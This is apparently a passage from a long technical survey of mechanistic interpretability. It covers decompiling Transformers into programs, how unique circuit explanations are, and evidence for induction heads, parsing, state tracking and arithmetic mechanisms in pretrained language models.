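| | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | opening, end |

There is only one start marker, so its share is one divided by the length, and the MLP can use that share as a unit for measuring depth. The network doesn't need a stack because there is only one type of bracket. Nothing in the library matched this MLP. Huang and colleagues worked out its rule from its responses to sample inputs, so the most important step in the program depends on human interpretation. The networks for maximum depths 2 and 12 used a more complicated version, in which opening and closing brackets get different attention weights.

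For copying a string without repeats, the method recovered the two-head induction construction, this time entirely from library operations. The sorting program works one number at a time. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, the head at 9 attends mostly to 10, the next larger number, and an MLP keeps only the entry with the largest share of attention. At 15, no number is larger, so attention spreads out, which causes the MLP to end the list.

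### Which networks they could decompile

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. At least one network generalised to the longer inputs on eight of 11 algorithmic tasks. The method recovered a program for each of those eight, but not for the other three (PARITY, addition and copying with repeats). Networks generalised on 14 of 17 formal languages. The method recovered programs for nine of those 14 and for none of the other three.

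Success means that the program gives the same answer as the network on at least 90% of random inputs up to length 150. Two answers match only if they agree at every position that counts, which is demanding for copying. If a program had a 99.8% chance of agreeing with the network on each symbol independently, it would match only 82% of 100-symbol answers. The criterion is easier to meet for MAJORITY, where the answer is a single symbol and a program could pass despite being wrong about many of the closest votes. After the final step, the average match was 95%.

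For each task, these results come from the network that generalised best in a search over sizes and training settings. When Huang and colleagues repeated one setting with ten random seeds, only one network learned to count from one number to another at the longer lengths, and the method recovered a program only once. The results for all eight tasks therefore describe what training can produce, which may not be what it usually produces. The link between generalisation and decompilation was also weaker across seeds. All ten networks generalised when copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, but the method decompiled only seven. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, it decompiled two networks although none of the ten generalised.

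### What a failed extraction shows

When no program can be recovered from a network that does not generalise, Huang and colleagues conclude that the network probably has no short program inside it. But their test partly guarantees this result. One of their copying networks correctly copied all strings of up to 50 symbols, 8.3% of those with 51 to 100 and none of the longer ones. If lengths are spread evenly, a perfect copying program agrees with this network on only about 36% of inputs. The test requires 90% agreement, so the program would fail even if the network ran exactly that program on short strings.

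They checked this by decompiling six such networks on the training lengths alone. The method now succeeded on three, so those three do have short programs for the inputs they handle well. It still failed almost completely on the other three, and this failure is better evidence of a tangled mechanism.

The method can also fail when its assumption about layer normalisation doesn't hold. The network for brackets of depth 3 was right on every test string, but the method could not decompile it because fixing the standard deviation changed its outputs. A short program for the task does exist, since replacing the 4 in the depth-4 program with a 3 produces one. The method would also reject some networks whose algorithms we know. For example, the two-layer bracket construction by Yao and colleagues uses layer normalisation to cancel a factor that shrinks with length, which a fixed constant cannot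 do.

The method failed on five generalising languages, all of which depended on layer normalisation in this way. One of them consists of strings in which the last symbol other than 2 is 0. The 2024 theory proves that this language has no program in extended C-RASP, and the networks in that study failed on longer strings. But this network classified every test string correctly. Huang and colleagues suspect that their random test strings were too easy.

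### Networks with a known program

A method could also return a plausible program that the network does not run. Measuring how often this happens requires networks whose programs are known, and Tracr can produce many of them. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them and trained a larger Transformer to predict each program from its compiled weights. On 1,000 new programs, 26% of its outputs were identical to the original and 73% computed the same function.

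In one of the mismatches, the original program and the answer applied different functions to a count. One took the absolute value, while the other returned the number if it was positive and 0 otherwise. A count is never negative, so the two always agree. Tracr's lookup table contains only values that the variable can take, so both versions should compile to the same weights. So even when the original program is known, it is not always the only correct answer.

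Methods that recover programs from compiled networks may not work on trained ones. Thurnherr and Riesen point out that Tracr's weights are mostly zeros in a regular arrangement, while gradient descent produces dense weights with no obvious structure. Their decompiler also had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it took as input.

*InterpBench* (2024) offers a compromise, with 86 networks trained by gradient descent to follow a known program. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs. The training uses interchange interventions, which are also a standard test of a proposed algorithm. Suppose we think a network computes XOR by checking whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both are. We run it on the input 1 0, where the answer is 1, but replace the activations that supposedly store "both are 1" with those from a run on 1 1. In the algorithm, changing this check from false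 to true changes the answer to 0, so if we are right, the network should also answer 0. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

*InterpBench* trains each network to match the program's output after these swaps. A stricter version of the method also trains the components outside the program's circuit. The weights are more realistic than Tracr's, but ordinary training does not reward a network for implementing a program, so a method that works on these 86 networks could still fail on ordinarily trained ones.

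### Transformers trained as programs

Another approach restricts the architecture so that every network it produces is already a program. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) give each variable its own coordinates, as Tracr does. Each head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. For each query value, the head learns a single key value to look for and copies from the nearest position with that key value. Other heads count matches, and the MLPs are lookup tables. Gradient descent cannot adjust an all-or-nothing choice, such as which variable to read, so training starts with mixtures of the options and gradually shifts each mixture toward a single option.

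With two heads, such a network learned the induction construction perfectly on a small task. On short versions of the seven RASP tasks from Weiss and colleagues, the best networks exceeded 99% accuracy on five, but reached only 76% on ranking symbols by frequency. Ordinary Transformers did better on most of these tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. But on labelling names in news text, the restricted network had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed names and false alarms, of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary Transformer.

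A readable program can still be hard to understand. One learned sorting program had about 300 lines of Python and relied on rules of thumb. For example, one head attended to a 1 when filling early positions and a 4 when filling later ones. The best sorting network used three layers with eight heads each, while the hand-written RASP program needs only two layers and one head. Friedman and colleagues blame optimisation, because they could write a perfect program within the same restrictions for many of the tasks.

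*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) examined programs of this kind more closely and found that accuracy per symbol was misleading. With the original training data, the best addition program got 75% of output symbols right but only 2.7% of whole answers. Changes to the training examples and settings later raised whole-answer accuracy to 76%. Another program, which counts how often each value occurs in a list, made no mistakes on its test sample, but a solver searching for counterexamples found that it gives the answer six for a list of seven 4s. The code shows that the program counts to seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stops at six because no training example needed a seven. A random test would rarely catch this, since only one in 46,656 random lists of seven values from six symbols repeats a single value throughout.

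The program made the error easy to fix. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts, five retrained networks gave the correct output for all 335,922 possible lists of up to seven values. An exhaustive check is stronger evidence than any test sample, but it quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. For a related task, the solver took about 100 minutes on inputs of total length seven and had not finished length eight after eight hours.

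Sharpening mixtures into discrete choices can also ruin a good solution. Partway through training, an addition network that still used mixtures got 90.5% of answers entirely right, but the discrete program extracted at that point got only 14.2%. On another task, all five networks exceeded 99.89% accuracy with mixtures, but only one of their final programs scored 100%.

For frequency ranking, the programs had more than 2,000 lines. Lee and colleagues traced one error to a correct count whose learned weights tipped the choice towards the wrong symbol. They could explain individual mistakes this way, but they did not recover the ranking algorithm.

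Researchers have since tried to make this approach more practical. In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) aimed to narrow the performance gap, but when Lee and colleagues implemented the paper's changes for frequency ranking, average accuracy per symbol fell from 82% to 65%. *Weights to Code* extends the approach to continuous variables and describes a network that also sharpens its choices gradually.

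### Many explanations of one small network

The code completely describes the computation of a network trained as a program, but several programs may pass the same tests for an ordinary network. Méloux and colleagues base this objection on their tiny XOR network. Its 85 working subnetworks have 45,543 consistent readings as logic gates in total, and the two formulas they tested match the network in 159 places, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

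A single unit can be read as computing different functions. Suppose its activation is the sum of two input bits, so it is 0 for 00, 1 for 01 and 10, and 2 for 11. The unit computes OR if we treat activations above 0.5 as true, and AND if we raise the cut-off to 1.5. The rest of the network rules out some combinations of readings, but a network with spare units leaves many others possible.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the two hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places that matched a formula rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading, and preferring the sparsest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one.

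These totals overstate the disagreement about algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two parts of a network as two incompatible explanations. The networks are small MLPs, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so the task rules out very few explanations. A program for strings, by contrast, has to match the network on inputs of many lengths.

Huang and colleagues pruned each of 21 decompilable Transformers several times with different penalties. For ten networks, every run that passed the 90% test gave the same program. For 17, every run's set of connections either contained the published one or was part of it. Networks that use different layers or heads can also have the same program, because programs don't specify layers or heads. For example, ten networks trained to find the most frequent symbol had seven different sets of connections after pruning but only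 one program. However, all these runs used the same search method, which favours small programs. Méloux and colleagues enumerated the alternatives, so they could find explanations that such a search would miss.

The ambiguity also occurs in pretrained language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families and found that more than one could produce the same answer. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

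### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some researchers reply that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation lets us predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues describe one such dispute. Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can succeed by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use. Wu and colleagues answered, among other things, that the resulting explanation is still useful because it predicts what happens. That is a good defence if we want to edit the network, but it doesn't establish what the network does when nobody intervenes, which a how-actually explanation requires.

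A second reply is to demand more of an explanation. The full theory of causal abstraction requires an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to give a causal justification for any component it leaves out. An explanation of the XOR network by one of its 85 subnetworks would then also have to account for the units outside that subnetwork, some of which belong to other working subnetworks. Méloux and colleagues suggest this approach, along with testing each explanation against several criteria, but they doubt that uniqueness is always achievable. Similarly, physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that posit different entities and make the same predictions.

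Sun and Toneva instead group explanations into equivalence classes. Two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test makes a variant of each network by changing parts that do not affect the behaviour, then asks whether the network's internal vectors are more similar to its own variant's or to the other network's. If the two networks share an algorithm, each result should be equally likely, so two comparisons should favour the variants once on average. If the algorithms differ, the comparisons should favour the variants nearly every time. With $m$ as the average number of results per pair of comparisons that favour the variants, the score is

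$$1 - |m - 1|$$

which is 1 when the networks are indistinguishable and 0 when they are always distinguishable.

Sun and Toneva calibrated this score on networks with known programs. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four hand-written RASP programs sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They produced 100 varied networks for each program. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high, pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. The score therefore also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

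For a network without a known program, the test still requires someone to decide which parts do not matter. If several circuits are each sufficient, that decision depends on which circuit the researcher happened to find. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studies how claims about circuits change when researchers make different but defensible analytical choices. Measurements showed that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so we cannot treat them as members of one equivalence class.

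## Evidence from pretrained language models

Most of the trained networks discussed so far learned one small task, often one researchers chose because they already knew an algorithm for it. A language model learns to predict text, and nobody specifies how it should copy a name or add two numbers. Researchers have both a construction and measurements from larger models for four abilities: copying repeated text, parsing sentences, keeping track of changing situations, and arithmetic. Nearly all the measurements come from models with at most 70 billion parameters, released between 2019 and 2025, and many come from much smaller ones.

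### Induction heads

The two-head induction construction copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues proposed that these induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) summarises the original evidence, which came from attention-only models with one to three layers. Induction heads appeared during training just as in-context learning improved, and removing them made in-context learning worse.

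Heads that behave like the second head of the construction are easy to find. The standard test repeats a random sequence and measures how much attention a head gives, at each repeated token, to the token that followed its first occurrence. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

But many prompts require more than copying. In the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, tall:", an induction head at the last colon finds the two earlier colons and copies what followed one of them, "cold" or "small". The head can't copy the right answer, "short", because it does not occur in the prompt.

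Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about what the task is. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, then inserted the average into a prompt with shuffled answers. A head scored highly if this made the correct answer more likely. Across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score overlapped little or not at all. But induction heads also tended to have fairly high function-vector scores, so removing them could damage both mechanisms.

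To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed each kind while sparing the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads lowered it substantially.

Olsson and colleagues' measure, the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th token, gives a different ranking. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more, although the difference was smaller in larger models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds the same split in three other kinds of model, and that removing induction heads does more damage later in a text. The construction therefore helps to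 explain how models use long contexts, but not how larger models learn most tasks from a few examples.

Induction heads matter most when the task is to continue a pattern. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on synthetic token sequences. Removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters also got much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), removing more than three induction heads stopped a model from detecting the target patterns, though it partly recovered when the repetition was semantic.

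These experiments show that the heads are necessary, but the construction specifies more than that. The construction's MLPs do nothing, yet in the smallest model in *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the MLP from the top induction head's layer harmed copying more than removing the head. Removing a whole MLP can disrupt many things at once, so this is weak evidence that the MLP takes part in induction. Removing the head also doesn't test the construction's central variable, which is the stored identity of the previous token.

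Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through training. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps models learn the more complex one. If so, the construction describes a stage that some heads pass through. The largest models they tested had seven billion parameters, so it is unclear whether induction heads continue to become less important in much larger models.

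### Parsing with the Inside-Outside algorithm

Researchers had already found that simple probes could recover approximate parse trees from BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) asked whether a Transformer of realistic size could run a parsing algorithm, and whether trained models do.

They used a probabilistic context-free grammar, which generates sentences by repeatedly replacing one symbol with others. A sentence might become a noun phrase and a verb phrase, for example, and each replacement rule has a probability. The Inside-Outside algorithm works backwards from the words. Its inside probability $P_A(i,j)$ is the probability that a symbol $A$ generates exactly the words from $i$ to $j$. If $r_{A \to BC}$ is the probability of replacing $A$ with $B$ and $C$, then

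$$P_A(i,j) = \sum_{k=i}^{j-1}\;\sum_{B,C} r_{A \to BC}\; P_B(i,k)\; P_C(k+1,j)$$

For example, a grammar might turn a verb phrase into a verb and a noun phrase with probability 0.6, a verb into "saw" with probability 0.1, and a noun phrase into "stars" with probability 0.05. In the sentence "she saw stars", the inside probability of "saw stars" as a verb phrase is then 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.003. The inside-outside algorithm computes inside probabilities from short phrases to long ones, then goes back down to compute outside probabilities, which cover the rest of the sentence around each phrase. Multiplying a phrase's inside and outside probabilities gives a measure of how plausible the phrase is as part of the whole sentence.

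In the construction, each position stores the inside probabilities of all the phrases that start or end there. An attention score multiplies the numbers stored at two positions and adds up the results. If the query and key matrices contain the rule probabilities for $A$, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is the double sum above. The head uses ReLU instead of softmax, so the scores aren't normalized to sum to one. The first layer computes the inside probabilities of two-word phrases, the second those of three-word phrases, and so on. For sentences of up to $L$ words and a grammar with $N$ symbols, the network needs $2L-1$ layers, $N$ heads per layer and a width of $2NL+1$.

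An English grammar learned from newspaper text has about 1,600 symbols. For 25-word sentences, the construction therefore has 49 layers, 1,600 heads per layer and a width of about 80,000. BERT has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a width of 768.

Zhao and colleagues shrank the network in two steps. They first kept only the 20 most frequent phrase symbols and 45 part-of-speech symbols. They then compressed the 20 phrase probabilities into 15 numbers, which was possible because some of the probabilities tend to rise and fall together. In the table, F1 measures how well the resulting trees match human annotations, and lower perplexity means better predictions of a missing word.

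| Version | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full grammar | 78.8 | 50.8 |
| 20 phrase symbols, 45 parts of speech | 71.9 | 55.2 |
| The same, compressed to 15 numbers | 71.3 | 55.5 |

A baseline that always branches to the right scores below 40. With the approximations, the compressed version needs only 15 heads and a width of 1,275 for 25-word sentences, both close to BERT's. It still needs $2L+1$ layers, or 51 for these sentences, which is not close to BERT's depth.

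Zhao and colleagues trained networks similar to BERT on sentences generated from the grammar. These sentences have syntax but no coherent meaning, so a probe cannot guess the tree from what the words mean. A linear probe on a 12-layer network recovered trees with an F1 of 71, compared with 82 for the Inside-Outside algorithm and less than 41 for a probe on the input embeddings. A probe with a hidden layer also predicted the algorithm's phrase probabilities. On human-written sentences, its predictions correlated with those probabilities at 0.93 for two-word phrases and 0.77 for ten-word phrases.

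These results show that the activations contain much of the information the algorithm computes, but they don't show that the networks run the algorithm. A three-layer network did almost as well as the 12-layer one, with an F1 of 70 for its trees and a correlation of 0.75 for ten-word phrases. In the exact construction, three layers are enough only for two-word sentences, so this network must have obtained the information in some other way.

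Zhao and colleagues also prove that the Inside-Outside algorithm achieves the lowest possible loss when predicting missing words in text generated by such a grammar. Training to reduce this loss may therefore lead networks to compute similar probabilities. But the loss depends only on the predictions, so any other method that makes the same predictions achieves the same loss.

The probe itself may also learn part of the parsing task. To check this, Zhao and colleagues gave each word an arbitrary label and trained probes to predict it. At the ninth layer, the linear probe was right 60% of the time on this control task and 80% on the parsing task. The probe with a hidden layer scored 69% and 81%, so the hidden layer helped almost entirely with fitting arbitrary labels. As with the probes for in-context regression, only an intervention could show that the network uses the information. We could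 raise the stored probability that "saw stars" is a verb phrase and check whether predictions elsewhere in the sentence change as the grammar requires.

No network in this comparison learned from ordinary text, and the largest had 12 layers. In models trained on such text, Maudslay and Cotterell found that probes recovered syntax trees much less well from grammatical nonsense, which suggests that the probes relied partly on meaning. Zhao and colleagues left next-word prediction models for future work.

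### Automaton shortcuts and state tracking

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that a Transformer can simulate a finite automaton in far fewer layers than there are input symbols, even though the automaton updates its state once per symbol. Each symbol acts as a function that takes every possible state to a new one, and we can combine two such functions without knowing the current state. With eight symbols, the first layer combines neighbours into four pairs, the second combines the pairs into two groups of four, and the third combines those groups. A hundred symbols take seven layers. The width grows in proportion to the number of states, and the MLPs' width grows with the square of that number.

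For many automata, a Transformer's depth need not grow with input length. The Krohn-Rhodes theorem breaks any automaton down into simple parts. For solvable automata, these parts are counters that wrap around and memories that can be overwritten. One Transformer layer can simulate each part, and the number of parts depends only on the automaton. Tracking the order of three objects as they change places is solvable, but tracking five is not, and no Transformer with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and logarithmic precision can do it at every input length unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class.

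Liu and colleagues trained small Transformers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 symbols. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy, although training was unstable. The networks did worse on longer sequences and when the proportion of 1s changed. On PARITY, we would expect this from a network that counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is odd, because it has rarely seen some counts. In a task that involves moving along a line with a wall at each end, some attention heads detected the last wall reached, as in the construction for that task. Liu and colleagues do not claim that their networks match the proofs more generally.

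In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked for these algorithms in pretrained models. They further trained GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of open models, to track three or five objects through 100 rearrangements. They changed the first rearrangement and tested which activations they had to restore to recover the original answer. If a model combines neighbouring groups, information about the first step moves to roughly position 2 after one layer, 4 after two and 8 after three, so the number of positions to restore doubles with each layer. If a model worked through the sequence step by step, that number would grow by one per layer.

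Some models matched the doubling pattern. The others first worked out whether the overall rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, then found the remaining information by a similar doubling process. None showed the step-by-step pattern or the fully parallel one that the fixed-depth construction for three objects would produce. Pythia models usually learned the first method if they had already trained on text and the second if they had not, while GPT-2 models learned each about half the time. The first method generally worked on longer sequences than the second.

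This is the closest match of the four cases because the theory supplied the algorithm and the experiments ruled out specific alternatives. Li and colleagues still describe the patterns as necessary but not sufficient evidence for the two algorithms. The models had trained on hundreds of thousands of rearrangement sequences before the test, so the results show what a pretrained model can learn to do. Li and colleagues leave open whether it does the same when reading a story.

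Two studies from 2026 suggest that it does not, at least for short passages. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models with up to 70 billion parameters a description of the objects in seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and a question about one box. In CodeLlama-13B, a model trained on code, probes at the final token predicted whether an object was in the box in question with about 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. But probes for the location of each mentioned object were right less than 30% of the time, where chance is about 12%. Probes could not read the box's earlier contents from earlier layers either. The model seems to gather everything relevant at once when it reaches the question.

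Tang and colleagues also found that the models handle removal by marking the object with a tag that suppresses it everywhere, not just in the box it left. From this they predicted new kinds of error, which the models did make. Cancelling the tag partly fixed these errors. No one would have predicted them from an automaton construction, because a correct construction makes no errors.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied how four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters handle swaps. Suppose Box R holds a rabbit, Box S holds a sock, and the text then swaps their contents. Transplanting activations between prompts supported the view that the models leave their record of the boxes unchanged and, when asked about R, look up what S held at the start, rather than updating the record immediately. In Gemma-2-9B, 38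 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. Oh and Demberg then copied the attention pattern of one group of these heads from a prompt in which the answer was in a different place. This raised the score of the object at that place in the original prompt by 6.79. When only the objects differed between the prompts, the new object's score rose by 0.26. This group therefore selects a place to read from and does not carry the object itself.

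This mechanism resembles an induction-style lookup with a redirection more than an automaton shortcut, but a single swap hardly requires a model to combine steps. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks into four classes, from retrieving values that never change to tracking any finite set of states. Tasks that rearrange five objects many times belong only to the last class. The box experiments do not show how a language model would handle such a sequence written in ordinary prose.

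### Arithmetic by angles or by rules

Small networks trained on modular addition place numbers on circles and add their angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using sums of two numbers, each from 0 to 99. They modelled each number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

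To add 37 and 48 on the circle of period 10, we go seven tenths of a turn and then another eight tenths, ending half a turn from the start, so the last digit is 5. On the circle of period 100, the same sum ends at 0.85 of a turn. Neighbouring answers are 3.6° apart on this circle but 36° apart on the period-10 circle, so each circle supplies information that the other represents poorly.

Replacing a number's activations with the fitted helix preserved most of their effect, raising the correct answer's score by 7.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for the original activations. In GPT-J, attention moves the two numbers' helices to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm, though they acknowledge that it might be one of several methods. They could not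 isolate the step that combines the two helices, and a helix for the sum does not distinguish the Clock from the Pizza algorithm, which also ends with the angle of $a+b$.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion from some of the same models. They found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for arithmetic in Llama3-8B, and that most of these neurons follow simple rules. One neuron, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. The model identifies the answer by combining many such rules, none of which is sufficient alone. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with a general algorithm.

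91% of the important neurons matched at least one type of rule. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Wrong answers occurred because the rules that applied gave the correct answer too little total support, not because there were too few relevant rules.

The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 can be described as following a rule or as detecting a position on the circle of period 10. Labelling neurons one at a time cannot show whether they form one algorithm, because that depends on how they work together. The trigonometric account is also narrower. The helix did well on addition and subtraction, but a general-purpose summary of the activations did better on three other tasks, including integer division. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four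 basic operations and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to it. They regard Fourier features (the circles) as only part of the mechanism.

Later work has found intermediate steps organised by digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for ones, tens and hundreds. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues traced circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found features that track the ones digit and the tens digit of a sum. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found the same kinds of feature in single neurons of Llama 3.1 8B.

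*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a plausible construction that turned out to be wrong. To find the month six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same 28 neurons as for ordinary sums, and later converts 14 to February. The model represents months as points on a circle, so we might have expected it to add angles on a circle of 12 instead. The 28 neurons form groups, each of which computes the sum for one circle with a period such as 2, 5 or 10.

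Feucht and colleagues tested this by transplanting the result from the question about August into an unrelated addition problem. The model gave the expected sum in more than 60% of transplants, sometimes with an extra 100 (114 instead of 14), and it never gave a month. The circle of months was present at the word "August", but not at the place and layer where the model combined the two inputs. A probe at "August" would therefore have found a real structure but suggested the wrong algorithm. When the model answered the original question with the wrong month, transplants still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so many mistakes probably happen when the model converts the sum to a month.

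These neurons follow rules, as Nikankin and colleagues would expect, and together they add angles, as Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed. The evidence for this combined account comes from one model with eight billion parameters. Feucht and colleagues had to make the circular features ten times larger than normal to steer its answers, which suggests that the rest of the network also influences the result. Tokenization also affects the computation. The Llama models represent a number such as 158 as one token, while Gemma-2-9B splits it into digits and needs extra steps to combine them.

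Anthropic's researchers have applied circuit tracing to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the method has its own gaps. They report in Transformer Circuits Thread that they often had to change features far beyond their normal range to affect the model's answers, which suggests that their circuits are incomplete. In one case, the circuit lacked a key step because that step depended on how the model determines which positions attention reads from. Induction heads and the lookups in the box tasks depend on the same process.
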